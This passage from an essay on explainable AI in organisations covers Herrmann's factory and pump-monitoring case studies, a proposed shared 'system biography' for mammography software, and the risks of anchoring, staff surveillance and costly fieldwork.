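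One was at a car manufacturer's chassis division with about 1,500 staff, where Herrmann interviewed an operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. During testing, the software produced so many false alarms that operators, who had to inspect the machine after each one, began to collect warnings and deal with the urgent ones first. The other was at a company that makes pumps and monitors them for its customers, using machine learning software to detect unusual readings.

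At the pump company, explaining a warning required both data analysts, who could work out which readings had triggered it, and service technicians, who could judge whether those readings meant a fault or something rare but normal. When they understood the cause, they added a rule to an older, rule-based program. The next time the problem occurred, that program could display the rule behind its alarm, as the expert systems of the 1980s did. Staff gained a faithful explanation without having to examine the machine-learning model's inner workings, but only for problems they already understood.

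Herrmann concludes that explanation is often teamwork, and that managers have to allow time for it during normal work. Staff also need to know that their supervisors will support them if they reject the AI's output, and someone may have to pass the explanation on to customers. He distinguishes four levels of effort:

1. The company assumes that hardly anyone will need explanations once the system is in place.
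2. Individual specialists use them in exceptional cases.
3. Teams work them out together, with help from specialists.
4. The whole company uses them to justify decisions, including to its partners.

Herrmann presents his ten patterns of organisation as possible variations rather than best practice, and more effort isn't always better. For example, a company whose software gives reliable warnings about cheap parts may have little reason to hold meetings about them.

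Staff at the car manufacturer disagreed about who should be allowed to adjust the warnings. Middle managers considered giving this power to a few "key users", partly because they feared that operators would change the settings to save themselves work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. Herrmann thinks that letting operators make trial changes, which a team then reviews, makes better use of their experience. He concedes that such decisions can become informal and hard to trace. A shared record of who changed what, and why, would reduce that risk, so his proposal and social transparency would work better together.

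### Updates, anchoring and surveillance

Any record of a system's past behaviour loses value when the system changes. Suppose a vendor updates the mammography software after 360 of the 400 marks in the invented example. Only 40 marks come from the version in use, and a figure based on all 400 could mislead the radiologist. The hospital could label each entry with the software version and keep the old entries, because if it discarded them at every update, it might never collect enough cases of the rarer type. It could also run the new version on stored images, which would show where that version puts its marks but not how readers respond to them.

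Records of colleagues' decisions may anchor new ones. Some breast screening readers already avoided looking at the first reader's opinion because it could sway them against recalling a woman. A database could have the same effect on a larger scale. If readers dismiss a type of mark because their colleagues always have, fewer women with such marks will have tests, doctors will find fewer of their cancers, and the record will seem to confirm that readers were right to dismiss the marks.

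One remedy is to have users decide for themselves first. Herrmann describes using AI as a "sparring partner", where people work out their own solution before they ask for the system's proposal and compare the two. A system biography could do the same by hiding colleagues' decisions until the radiologist has entered her own. It could still show her the known outcomes, since these are evidence about the marks rather than opinions. The drawback is that she could learn from her colleagues only after deciding.

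Staff may also feel that their employer is watching them. Procter and colleagues anticipated this in their fourth requirement, and Garfinkel's clinicians were careful with their files for the same reason. A manager could use a record of who overruled the AI, and when, to see which radiologist disagreed with it most often. A radiologist who expected trouble might follow the software against her own judgement, or write reasons that would look good in an inquiry. The record would then contain more justifications and fewer of the honest doubts that colleagues could learn from.

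It might be better for a hospital to restrict what managers can use the record for than to remove names from the entries that colleagues see. Readers use their knowledge of each other to interpret a note, as Garfinkel observed, and an investigator may need to know who made a decision. Procter and colleagues leave such matters to each organisation's rules on maintaining the biography and monitoring performance. Staff would need to know those rules before they wrote their first entry.

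### Paying for fieldwork

All these designs depend on knowing how people work, which takes extensive fieldwork to learn. Hartswood and Procter did fieldwork in six screening centres, and Waardenburg followed one police station for 31 months. Procter and colleagues accept that researchers will have to keep investing in such work. They add that some of the savings promised by AI may be spent on checking and auditing it.

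Dourish warned in 2006 against asking ethnographers for a short list of recommendations. He argued that people who expect simple "implications for design" from ethnography misunderstand its purpose, which is to show how people and technology together create the circumstances in which the technology is used. Procter and colleagues agree, but think this understanding may eventually lead to technical recommendations.

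An earlier example from Button and Dourish helps explain the warning. Printers in a print shop had informal ways of evening out busy and slack periods. The company then introduced software based on a formal model of the workflow, which prevented this. The shop missed deadlines, and staff worked a lot of overtime. A recommendation to "support flexible scheduling" might have helped, but nobody could have written it, or known what it meant in practice, without first seeing what the printers did.

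Procter and colleagues hope to spread the effort of fieldwork across projects by turning findings into design patterns, which describe common features that designers can reuse. One pattern might cover treatment meetings and another the reading of medical images. They also plan a toolkit of methods for connecting fieldwork to design.

This is a reasonable answer to the problem of cost, but a pattern can hide the differences that the fieldwork revealed. Even the six British screening centres had different customs about leaving notes and showing the second reader the first decision, so a single pattern for reading mammograms would be wrong for at least one of them. A pattern would be more useful as a list of things to check, such as whether readers leave each other notes and who can see them. Hartswood and Procter's study suggests how this might work, since they spent two months in one centre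 and then only a week in each of the others.

### What researchers have built and tested

Some parts of these proposals exist as working software. Dourish built Prospero, a toolkit for programmers of collaborative software, using the technique that Dourish and Button later drew on for their accounts. They offered the file-copying account as an illustration, not as a tested product. Cai and colleagues' image search for pathologists finds similar cases, which is one function of a system biography, but the proposed biography would also include the AI system's own record and its users' decisions.

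The complete biography proposed in *Holding AI to Account* is still a plan. The evidence for social transparency described here comes from interviews about scenarios, and Dhar and colleagues' framework rests on a thought experiment. Herrmann comes closest to describing a proposal in everyday use, because the pump company's analysts and technicians interpreted warnings together. But he doesn't measure whether working together prevented more breakdowns than working separately would have, and several of his patterns come from the literature or from options that people had only discussed.

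A hospital could begin testing the idea without a complete biography. It could give one group of radiologists only the software's marks, a second group the marks and the outcomes of similar cases, and a third group all of this plus colleagues' past decisions. The cases would have to include some wrong marks and some cancers the software had missed. If the second group did better than the first, the outcomes would be worth collecting. If the third group then did worse than the second, the hospital would have reason to hide colleagues' opinions until each radiologist had formed her own.
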